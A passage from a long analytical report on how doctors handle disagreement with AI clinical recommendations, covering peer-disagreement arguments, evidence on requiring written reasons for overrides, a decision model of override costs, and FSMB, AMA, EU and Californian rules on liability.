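Above 94 per cent, deferring would produce more correct diagnoses. The calculation may underestimate how well the rule works, because it assumes the second doctor only votes, whereas Kempt and Nagel want the doctors to discuss their reasons. But doctors with similar training may make the same mistakes, which would lower the break-even point.

In *Agree to disagree*, a published reply, Jongsma and Sand (2022) question the assumption that a doctor needs no justification for agreeing with a system. A doctor and a system can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. The doctor therefore has to justify treating the system's output as confirmation. Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement with an opaque system calls for a second doctor, so does agreement, and the system then saves no time.

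This goes too far. In the example above, 97 per cent of the diagnoses on which doctor and system agreed would be correct. Where they disagreed, the system would be right 69 per cent of the time and the doctor 31 per cent. A hospital with few doctors to spare would do well to have them review the disagreements. But Jongsma and Sand have a point if the mistakes are not independent, since a blurred scan could mislead both doctor and system. Pozzi and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a system that shares a doctor's mistake makes the doctor more confident in it.

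Many doctors would ask a colleague if a doctor and a more accurate AI system disagreed. When *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* put this case to physicians, 108 of the 160 who answered said they would request a third opinion, 29 would side with the physician and 18 with the AI.

As written, the rule of disagreement covers diagnoses, so it does not apply to Dr Parker, who accepts PE-TER's. Pozzi and colleagues extend it to treatment and raise two objections. The first is that waiting for a colleague could delay urgent treatment, which is not very persuasive here because the patient is stable and Dr Parker plans to wait and watch anyway. The second is that the colleague might propose yet another treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots. This objection is better, because the guidelines are unsettled and two doctors could reasonably differ.

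### Whether a system can be a peer

Kempt and Nagel deny that a doctor can have a peer disagreement with an AI system, because the system cannot exchange reasons. They were writing about diagnostic systems that gave answers without explanations. Language models can now discuss a case, and a doctor can check the reasons they give even if these are rationalisations. If a model gave as its reason that surgeons had since repaired the cause of the patient's earlier bleeding, Dr Parker could look that up in the notes. The review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports the argument that an algorithm will never be an equal "sparring partner" for a physician, but that now looks too strong.

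Peers are also supposed to have the same evidence, and this condition is harder to meet. Dr Parker has seen the patient, while PE-TER can compare the case with many others. Clinicians who use AI disagree about how its expertise compares with their own. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some compared asking an AI system about a possible melanoma to asking a more expert colleague, while others compared it to asking a peer or someone less expert.

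A doctor can learn from a system that is not a peer. A doctor who thinks a patient has no fever should reconsider when a thermometer reads 40 degrees, even though the thermometer cannot explain its reading. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to combine a doctor's and an algorithm's judgements without any discussion, by adding the probabilities they give to each diagnosis and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent. If the doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 30 per cent and the algorithm puts it at 70, the combined figure is 50. This method gives both judgements equal weight, which makes sense only if the doctor and the algorithm are about equally reliable.

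On this approach, a disagreement with a machine is meaningful if it should change the doctor's mind to some degree. Whether it should depends on the system's record in similar cases and on whether the system detects anything the doctor has missed. Pozzi and colleagues similarly argue against treating either the doctor or the system as an authority, meaning a source that gives people reason to disregard their other evidence. They think Dr Parker should treat PE-TER's output as one more piece of evidence.

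### Sorting the disagreement first

Averaging the doctor's and the system's probabilities does not help when their diagnoses match but they differ on something else. Pozzi and colleagues propose identifying what a disagreement is about before trying to resolve it. It may be about what evidence each side has, how much weight the evidence deserves, or what matters most to the patient. Invented figures for the lung-clot case illustrate why this is useful.

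| Option (invented figures per 1,000 patients) | Dangerous clots prevented | Major bleeds caused, ignoring the patient's history | Major bleeds caused, if the history doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Short course | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Monitoring only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a major bleed is as bad as a dangerous clot. If PE-TER's data omit the patient's earlier bleeding, the full dose looks best, because it prevents 30 clots and causes 20 bleeds. With that history included, the full dose causes more harm than it prevents, and the short course is slightly better than monitoring. This would be a disagreement about evidence, and Dr Parker could resolve it by entering the missing history.

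PE-TER's calculation might include the history but give it less weight than she does. With these figures, the full dose remains the best option if the history raises the risk of bleeding by less than a fifth. She would need studies of similar patients or a specialist's advice to determine whether the increase is that small.

Finally, the disagreement could be about values, even if none of the figures are in dispute. If a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the short course does more harm than good and monitoring is best. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the two recommendations may be equally cautious, because PE-TER's guards against clots and Dr Parker's against bleeding.

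They suggest that Dr Parker might settle on the short course after considering PE-TER's recommendation. The figures above could support that choice, but a treatment is not better just because it is a compromise. With different figures, the short course could carry much of the bleeding risk and prevent few clots.

Sorting is difficult if the doctor does not know what the system has taken into account. In their invented case, Pozzi and colleagues first describe PE-TER as able to tailor its advice to patients with a high bleeding risk, but later suppose that it may rely mainly on the scan. Dr Parker could run it with and without the bleeding history to see whether the recommendation changed, much as the Allegheny screeners did with relatives. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest that systems should themselves show how uncertain they are and flag when they lack information that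 only the patient can give.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can cover every disagreement, and that some disagreements are worth leaving unresolved because they reveal real uncertainty. This is reasonable as a view about beliefs, but a doctor must still decide whether to give the patient a drug that night. In *EMBRACING HUMAN-AI DISAGREEMENT IN MEDICINE*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open which disagreements need resolving. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would order more tests if AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease.

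### Answering to the patient

A patient can ask why the doctor recommends a treatment, and a doctor who has deferred to an opaque system may have no good answer. Bjerring and Busch think this is a serious drawback of deferring, even when the system is better than any doctor. In their example, a network trained on data from millions of patients estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92 per cent chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. It uses hundreds of variables, and no scientist can explain why they predict the disease. Her doctor accepts the estimate but cannot tell her why her risk is so high. In another version, the network ranks removal of both breasts far above the hormonal treatment Mary prefers. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but cannot explain why the hormonal one would probably fail. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed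 decision.

Mary may want to know what caused her risk. Nobody can tell her, though doctors often cannot say why a particular person develops cancer. She may also want to know why she should believe the estimate. Her doctor can help more with that question by telling her how many women with similar scores developed the disease and whether the tests included women like her. He cannot tell her whether she is an exception, and if she mentions something unusual in her family history, he may not know whether the network has already taken it into account.

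*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that informed consent requires doctors to give the reasons for their recommendations even when they use opaque AI. *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* requires only that an explanation be available if the patient requests one.

If Dr Parker deferred, she would be in a more awkward position than Mary's doctor, because she has her own reasons against the treatment. She could explain how blood thinners work and describe PE-TER's record. But if the patient asked what she would have chosen herself, she would have to admit that it was monitoring. If she overruled PE-TER, she could explain her own choice but perhaps not why the system recommended something else.

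Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably choose between rival authorities they are not equipped to assess, and leaves the decision with the clinician, who has a duty to act in the patient's interests. That is sensible when the dispute is about how much an earlier bleed raises the risk of another. But the patient knows best how bad a bleed would be compared with a clot, and in the invented figures that comparison decides between a short course and monitoring. Dr Parker can ask about it without asking the patient to judge PE-TER.

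## What happens when a written reason is required

A doctor who departs from a recommendation may have to explain the decision to colleagues as well as to the patient. Some hospitals, companies and Chinese courts require people to explain such departures in writing. This creates a record, and having to write a reason can also change the decision. Researchers can test this effect by imposing the requirement on some people and not others and comparing what they decide.

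### Adjusting a forecast

Companies use statistical software to predict demand, and their staff then adjust the figures. The software makes predictions rather than recommendations, and the methods in these studies are much older than current AI, but forecasters still have to choose between its output and their own judgement. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted an average of 75 per cent of the forecasts.

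At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Small changes made little difference or did harm, and more than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. Large changes usually helped. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes badly wrong. If so, expecting to answer for a change discouraged people from making poorly informed ones, even without a written reason.

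Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of getting people to make better use of statistical forecasts when a foreseeable event, such as a sales promotion, will disturb a regular pattern. *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* explains that people can do better than software in these cases because such events may be too rare for reliable statistical estimates. But earlier research had found that people changed reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignored other forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point.

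One of Goodwin's methods made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for the change. Both led people to use the forecasts better and improved accuracy. The third method, which had people give an adjustment, such as "add 50", instead of a new forecast, was less successful.

The default worked without anyone giving a reason. Some of the benefit of requiring a reason may therefore come from the extra step, which is enough to stop someone who was only tinkering. The third method added no such step, which may be why it helped less.

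Requiring a written reason is unlikely to stop people from departing from a recommendation if they can always think of one. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters had a ready explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. In their illustration, a forecaster attributes a rise in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase, and says customers didn't do this before the previous year's increase because interest rates were high. Fildes and Goodwin also repeat a story that Bloomberg News attributed a rise in US government bond prices to Saddam Hussein's capture in 2003, then half an hour later attributed a fall to the same event.

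In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. In a separate article in *Interfaces*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) advise companies to require written justifications and also to assess how the adjustments turn out. Assessing the results would expose a forecaster who can plausibly justify any adjustment, whether or not it improves the forecast.

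### Antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested whether accountable justification, in which an alert asks the clinician for a written reason, would reduce this. The randomised trial lasted 18 months and involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The alerts followed fixed rules, so the trial is not evidence about current AI.

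The pilot study *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes the alert, which appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. It summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to enter a reason that colleagues could see. A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

The trial also tested two other interventions. One suggested alternatives to antibiotics on the ordering screen. The other, peer comparison, emailed clinicians a monthly comparison of their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. Clinicians could receive any combination of the three interventions, or none, and every clinician received education about the guidelines.

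Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. It fell 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. The fall was also significantly larger than in the control group with peer comparison, but not with suggested alternatives. The pilot had found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

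The researchers then switched the interventions off and followed the clinicians for another year, which included 7,489 patient visits for infections that did not call for antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. Infection Control Today gives the prescribing rates at the start and end of that year:

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing when the interventions stopped | A year later |
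|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between accountable justification and the control shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, partly because the control group improved. The gap between peer comparison and the control shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5 but remained statistically significant. According to Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggested that peer comparison made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas accountable justification relied on the prompts.

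The prompt seems more likely to have worked at the moment of ordering than by teaching doctors that their reasons were poor, since one would expect more of the effect to last if they had learned that. It may have made doctors stop and think, or made the prescription more trouble than it was worth, but the trial does not show which. Jeffrey Linder, one of the researchers, suggested that clinics might keep the interventions permanently, which makes sense on either explanation.

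Antibiotic prescribing is also an unusually favourable case for requiring a reason. In the pilot, the software showed no alert for patients whom the guideline exempted because of conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, so many justified departures never required a written reason. Most of the prescriptions that still set off an alert were probably unnecessary, so even a requirement that deterred good and bad departures equally would have stopped more bad ones.

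### Tests for older patients

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial involving less clear-cut decisions. Sixty primary-care practices in the Chicago area, with 371 clinicians, were randomised to receive brief online education, either alone or with alerts that were also rule-based. One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, used to screen for prostate cancer, for a man of 76 or older. Another appeared when a clinician ordered a urine test without a specific reason for a woman of 65 or older. A third warned about treating diabetes too aggressively in patients of 75 or older.

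The alerts for the two tests asked for a written reason, but the diabetes alert did not. After 18 months, the researchers compared the changes in the two groups of practices, adjusting for differences between them:

| Decision | Did the alert ask for a reason? | Effect per 100 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| PSA test | Yes | −8.7 |
| Urine test without a specific reason | Yes | −5.5 |
| Overtreatment of diabetes | No | −1.4 |

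The written reason may not explain the larger effects, because the decisions also differed in other ways. Not ordering a test is easier than changing a drug regimen that a patient is used to. The alerts also warned of harms, and the PSA alert added that most of the doctor's colleagues rarely ordered the test for patients of that age. Persell and colleagues did not test the parts of the alerts separately. They mention a trial by Ho and colleagues of similar alerts, including one for PSA tests, that did not ask for reasons or stress harms. It found no significant reduction in overuse. But in a non-randomised study, a simple recommendation reduced PSA testing among veterans in Los Angeles.

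The urine result has another explanation. The researchers counted a test as having no specific reason if the clinician had not recorded a relevant diagnosis or symptom. A doctor could improve the figures by recording "urinary frequency" and ordering the same test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows better documentation, not necessarily less testing. The total number of urinalyses among all women aged 65 or older fell by only about 1 per 100. Better documentation is useful to the next doctor, but a hospital that wants to reduce testing should track the total number of tests.

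The trial also did not establish that the PSA tests doctors gave up were the unnecessary ones. The researchers did not distinguish men with symptoms from men without, and they did not follow patients long enough to see whether less testing did harm. They found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections. Slightly more of the patients whose diabetes had been tightly controlled later developed very high blood sugar, about 0.5 per 100. The diabetes alert had no reason prompt, so having to justify a decision did not cause this, but it shows that a trial can miss harms if it counts only departures from a guideline.

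### Who will read the reason, and when

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when it reduces errors of judgement, has no effect on them or makes them worse. In an interview in The Atlantic that covers similar work, a researcher said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the ones that do are specialised and carefully designed.

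According to Tetlock, people often think more self-critically if they learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. They then try to anticipate objections. If they know the audience's views, they can avoid that effort by adopting them.

The antibiotic prompt does not meet these conditions very well. By the time it appears, the doctor has usually examined the patient and chosen a drug, so the typed reason may only defend that choice. The guideline on the screen also makes it obvious which answer colleagues will accept. After a few weeks, doctors expect the prompt and may think about their reasons earlier, but they may also just conform. Conforming is good when it prevents an unnecessary prescription, but bad if the doctor has noticed something that the guideline does not account for.

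Conformity can also influence which reasons people write down. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A doctor who doubts a recommendation for two reasons may record only the more acceptable one.

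People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (its process) or for how it turned out (its outcome). A written reason mainly concerns the process. Process accountability does not punish a doctor for bad luck, but *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which it improved judgement only in fairly simple tasks.

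In those simple tasks each cue counts separately, as in a points score, whereas in the more complex tasks the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Process accountability helped people analyse how much each cue mattered, but that was not enough when the cues interacted. Much expert intuition consists of recognising a combination of cues, so asking an experienced nurse to explain a worry may improve her judgement less than asking a forecaster to explain an adjustment. The experiments do not imply, however, that people always become worse at complex judgements when they have to explain them.

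Researchers have also tested whether accountability makes people check automated systems more carefully. Automation can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not report it (an omission error) or to follow the system when other evidence shows that it is wrong (a commission error). In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Making some pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better, whichever group they were in.

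Pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they do. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people, and their results also concern participants who saw themselves as accountable. If feeling accountable is what helps, requiring people to fill in a text box may do little to produce that feeling.

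These studies concern accountability for performance. Most override prompts require a reason only when people disagree with the system, so a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation does not have to write anything. Such a rule could plausibly increase commission errors, although none of these experiments tested it.

### What a departure costs

A written reason takes little time to give, but it creates a record with the writer's name on it. Albright's research on bail suggests that exposure to blame can matter more than the effort of overriding a recommendation. Kentucky judges could override one with a few words on the phone, yet lenient recommendations still made them more lenient.

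Albright considers whether a recommendation only gives judges information, in which case it should not affect those who already know the defendant's risk level. The other possibility is that it changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, which should make judges more lenient even when they learn nothing new. She therefore looked at people facing minor charges who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could tell without a checklist that these defendants were low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points when the recommendation was introduced.

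This fits her view that following a recommendation shields judges from blame. She also gives examples of the extra blame that can follow a departure. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist said it was hard to let a student go after a system had labelled the student high-risk.

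Gersen and Stephenson (*Over-Accountability*, 2014) discuss a wider version of this problem, in which holding officials to account makes them serve the public less well. A judge who may lose an election over one notorious release has an incentive to detain people who should be released. Requiring the judge to write down a reason could strengthen that incentive, since a reporter could quote the reason.

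McLaughlin and Spiess show how this cost affects decisions. In their model a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient to hospital, admission is safe and sending the patient home is risky. Let *p* be the chance that the patient needs hospital care. An unnecessary admission costs *a*, and sending home someone who needs care costs *b*. The doctor should send the patient home if

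*p* × *b* ≤ (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is the same as *p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Now suppose that a system recommends admission. If the doctor sends the patient home anyway and it turns out badly, the doctor suffers an additional loss, *d*, such as an audit or a reprimand. The threshold falls to

*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

The extra loss therefore makes the doctor follow the recommendation more often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make decisions worse but never better, because the doctor acts on less of what he or she knows. They also prove that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none, since a recommendation that contains nothing new to the doctor only adds the fear of contradicting it.

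### A good departure abandoned

In this model the penalty applies only to departures that turn out badly. The effort of writing a reason applies to every departure, so it needs a separate term, which McLaughlin and Spiess do not include. If *k* is the cost of explaining and there is no other penalty, the doctor will send the patient home only if

*p* × *b* + *k* ≤ (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* ≤ (*a* − *k*) / (*a* + *b*)

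As an invented example, suppose an unnecessary admission does 1 unit of harm and a wrongly refused admission does 9. If no explanation is required, the doctor should send home patients whose risk is up to 10 per cent. If sending a patient home requires a form that takes several minutes during a busy shift, and the doctor counts this as 0.25 units of harm, the threshold drops to 7.5 per cent.

| Chance that the patient needs hospital care | Expected cost of admitting | Expected cost of sending home | Sending home, including the explanation |
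|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 8 per cent | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The system recommends admitting both patients. The doctor has examined them and, after considering the recommendation, still thinks both should go home. For the first patient, the doctor fills in the form. For the second, sending the patient home would be better by 0.20, but the burden of writing the explanation is 0.25, so the doctor admits the patient and writes nothing. The hospital's records will show that the doctor agreed with the system. Fear of blame would have had the same result, because with *d* at 3 and no form to complete, the threshold is 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent.

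The doctor in this model always estimates the risk correctly and so never makes a bad departure, which means that requiring a reason cannot improve the doctor's decisions. The requirement can help only if people make mistakes, as bail judges and forecasters do. Suppose another doctor also puts a patient's risk at 8 per cent, but it is really 11 per cent, so admitting the patient is better by 0.10. The form deters this doctor from departing just as it deterred the first, but this time the patient benefits.

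Neither doctor can tell which of them has made the mistake. The requirement stops departures that seem to offer a small advantage, whether or not the doctor is right about them. In this example, stopping a wrong departure prevents a loss of 0.10, while stopping a right one causes a loss of 0.20. The requirement therefore does more good than harm only if it stops more than twice as many wrong departures as right ones, even before counting the time doctors spend on the forms they do complete.

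Explaining also takes more effort for some people and some reasons than for others, and tacit knowledge is the hardest to put in writing. A nurse can quickly type "on dialysis", but a nurse who is worried about a baby and cannot say why may need several minutes to write something that a colleague will probably find unconvincing. Stock phrases are the easiest to write, and a doctor with no particular reason can type "will monitor" in two seconds.

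There is some evidence outside the model that requiring a written reason can suppress good departures. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County sometimes agreed with a high score against their own judgement, and they found it tedious to write the explanation required for an override. But nobody has counted how many good departures such requirements prevent. The medical trials could not have done so, because they could not distinguish doctors who gave up on justified orders from those who gave up on mistaken ones.

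### When to require a reason

The trials best support requiring a written reason where most departures are mistakes and the good exceptions are easy to state or, better still, the software can recognise them in advance. Unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions fit this description, as do small adjustments to a sales forecast, since a company loses little if someone decides not to make one. The case is much weaker for bedside decisions that depend on how a patient looks, or where the system is often wrong.

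McLaughlin and Spiess suggest reducing the damage by making fewer recommendations that people are afraid to reject. When an algorithm's prediction is uncertain, it can withhold its recommendation, so the person can use private information without contradicting a recommendation. A hospital could apply the same idea to written reasons by requiring one when a doctor rejects a recommendation that has proved reliable in similar patients, and letting the doctor decide freely in borderline cases.

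Asking doctors for a reason before the recommendation appears would come closer to Tetlock's conditions, because they would not yet know which answer they would have to defend. But everyone would have to write a reason in every case, including those who go on to agree with the system, so this is practical only for decisions rare or serious enough to justify the time.

Rationalisation is harder to prevent, because a person can write a sincere reason that had nothing to do with the decision. An organisation can still check whether departures made for a given reason turn out well. Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing large errors to improve forecasts, without an atmosphere of blame. A forecaster who fears blame will choose a safe phrase, and the company will learn nothing from the record.

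When forecasters at their fourth company, a retailer, raised a forecast, they increased the average percentage error from 32 to 65 per cent. They were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales. An honest record of their reasons might have revealed this, but nobody had written it down. A rule discouraging upward changes would have made the forecasts look more accurate but could have left shelves empty.

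Tacit reasons need a different kind of entry on the form. A hospital could let nurses record that they are worried about a patient and cannot say why, and accept this as sufficient reason to order a test. It could also count how often these worries were right. The next doctor would learn more from that count than from a reason the nurse had invented to satisfy the form.

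## What medical rules ask of a doctor who departs from AI advice

A hospital that makes its doctors type a reason for rejecting AI advice is usually applying its own policy. Medical boards, doctors' associations and lawmakers have also begun to set out a doctor's duties when rejecting such advice. Much of this is guidance or lobbying, so doctors still answer mainly to their licensing board and to ordinary negligence law.

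### What the medical boards expect

The most specific American guidance is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). Its member boards license and discipline doctors but have no direct power over software. FSMB holds that a doctor who chooses to use an AI tool accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

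Under the guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who chooses a different treatment should document the reason and be prepared to defend it if the patient does badly. In both cases, the medical record must show what the doctor did with the AI's output.

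A doctor who accepts nearly every recommendation without reading it would fail this test, as would one who rejects them all. But the guidance explicitly asks for a written rationale only when the doctor departs from a recommendation. A doctor who agrees has to record how they used the output, but only has to be ready to explain why. So agreeing is a little less work, which could discourage some good departures.

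FSMB also says that the reason for a departure should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. The physician who changed the order for Adam Hart's patient in Nevada could have given that reason, since rushing fluid into someone with failing kidneys is dangerous. Dr Parker, in the invented case of the small lung clot, could not give it, because guidelines leave the choice of treatment to her. Both the full dose of anticoagulant that the AI system PE-TER recommends and the monitoring she prefers would therefore be acceptable care. To satisfy FSMB's wording, she would have to call the system's advice substandard, which she may not believe.

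A later passage, on systems too complex for anyone to understand, sets an easier test, in which the doctor has to explain why following or ignoring the output meets the standard of care. Dr Parker can do that without criticising PE-TER. The two tests give different answers whenever more than one treatment is acceptable, and boards would do better to use the second. FSMB's section on informed consent also supports the second test, because FSMB expects doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives with the patient and decide together. If the patient turns down a good treatment, that is sufficient reason for the doctor not to prescribe it.

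The same passage calls for doctors to give "a reasonable interpretation" of how an opaque system reached its output. This is strange, because a doctor guessing at the workings of PE-TER might write plausible reasons even for a wrong recommendation, as GPT-4V did when it explained another model's diagnoses of skin lesions. It would be more honest for Dr Parker to report something she had checked, such as whether the recommendation changed when she entered the patient's earlier bleed.

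### Who can demand the explanation

The patient can be the first to ask why a doctor departed from AI advice. Under guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI, and must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options without relying on it.

A medical board can ask a doctor to explain a departure from AI advice even if no patient was harmed. Between 2015 and 2019, failure to keep adequate records was the basis for 6 per cent of all disciplinary actions by state boards, so a doctor can be disciplined for a missing note even when the treatment was right. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants boards to scrutinize tools more closely when their work resembles the practice of medicine, so a system that recommends anticoagulants would get more scrutiny than one that books appointments.

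The guidance is advice to the boards, not law. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* notes that professional guidance in general is voluntary, unlike the laws that state legislatures have been passing. The boards' guidance may also change soon. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, a new group will reassess the 2024 policy and draft recommendations or model guidelines on topics including documentation and the standard of care. The group met in Washington in early October 2026. It is mainly interested in AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor, so it may have less to add about doctors who disagree with a recommendation.

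### The protection doctors want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, thinks rules like FSMB's put too much blame on doctors. In an article on its website, the AMA objected to principles that made physicians liable for harm caused by algorithms. Jesse Ehrenfeld argued on its behalf that accountability should rest with whoever is best placed to know and reduce a system's risks, such as its developer or an organisation that makes doctors use it.

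Many doctors share the concern about liability. In an AMA survey (2026), more than four in five physicians used AI in their work, up from 38 per cent in 2023. They ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI.

In late October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief dividing responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports its argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from AI harm when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. The brief also criticises indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In these clauses one party agrees to cover another's legal losses, so a software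 vendor can use them to pass the cost of a claim to its customers.

On November 9 the AMA's House of Delegates went further and voted to seek laws under which doctors could not be held liable for rejecting an AI system's advice or for not using the system at all, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also places liability for a defective product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. The AMA also wants protection for doctors who accept AI advice. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes its call for laws to shield those who use a product as intended but whose patients are injured anyway. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

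This policy commits the AMA to lobbying. It gives no doctor a defence in court.

The case for protecting doctors who accept AI advice is fairly strong when they could not have spotted its mistake. One of the AMA's examples is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may have no way to check. The vendor or the hospital could have prevented that error, and the patient could sue them instead of the doctor.

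Protecting doctors who reject advice raises a harder problem, because it could leave a patient's family with no one to hold responsible. Suppose a doctor dismisses a correct warning without examining the patient, who then dies. The family can't sue the vendor, because the software worked, and the hospital may have done everything it should, so the doctor may be the only one left to sue. Under a narrower law, rejecting AI advice would not in itself be negligent, but courts would still decide whether the doctor took reasonable care. That would protect Dr Parker, who examined her patient and had reasons for rejecting the advice, but not a doctor who dismissed a warning without an examination.

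Vendors can already use a doctor's freedom to disagree with their software as a legal defence. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause makes sense only if the doctor has enough information to correct the software. Otherwise the doctor is legally responsible for a decision that the software largely made. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

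The AMA and FSMB have been discussing their differences. On November 12 they released the proceedings of a joint forum, which set priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (*AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, posted by cfelixcpa, 2026). Like the AMA's policy, these priorities are for future rules. An AMA framework from October 2026, for AI agents that perform clinical functions, suggests how responsibility might eventually be divided. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By those criteria, Dr Parker would be accountable for ignoring a bleed she knew about, and the hospital for failing to tell her that PE-TER is never given a patient's bleeding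 history.

### A right to disagree

California's new law, AB 1979, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to KFF's summary, it requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. It might help a nurse in the position Melissa Beebe described in Sacramento, who believes she cannot override an alert on her own. But the duty falls on the facility, so a clinician who exercises that judgement poorly can presumably still lose a negligence case.

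The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a similar right, but places the duties mainly on the makers of AI systems. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Makers must design these so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse an output. Overseers should also be able to understand a system's limits and stay alert to relying on it too much. Under the original timetable, these requirements would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

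Article 14 requires that a doctor be able to reject an output, but does not specify when to do so or what reason to give. National negligence law still determines whether a particular rejection was careless. The Act and the Californian law would help a doctor whose software or employer made disagreement difficult. Neither would help Dr Parker much, because she can already disagree with PE-TER and worries about what happens if she is wrong.

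### Britain's two liabilities

Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists, published a paper on that worry in 2026. Phillips (2026) quotes its account in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. Doctors who reject an appropriate AI output may face an allegation of negligence if the patient comes to harm. If they follow an inappropriate output and the patient is harmed, they risk becoming a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim even though they had little control over the system.

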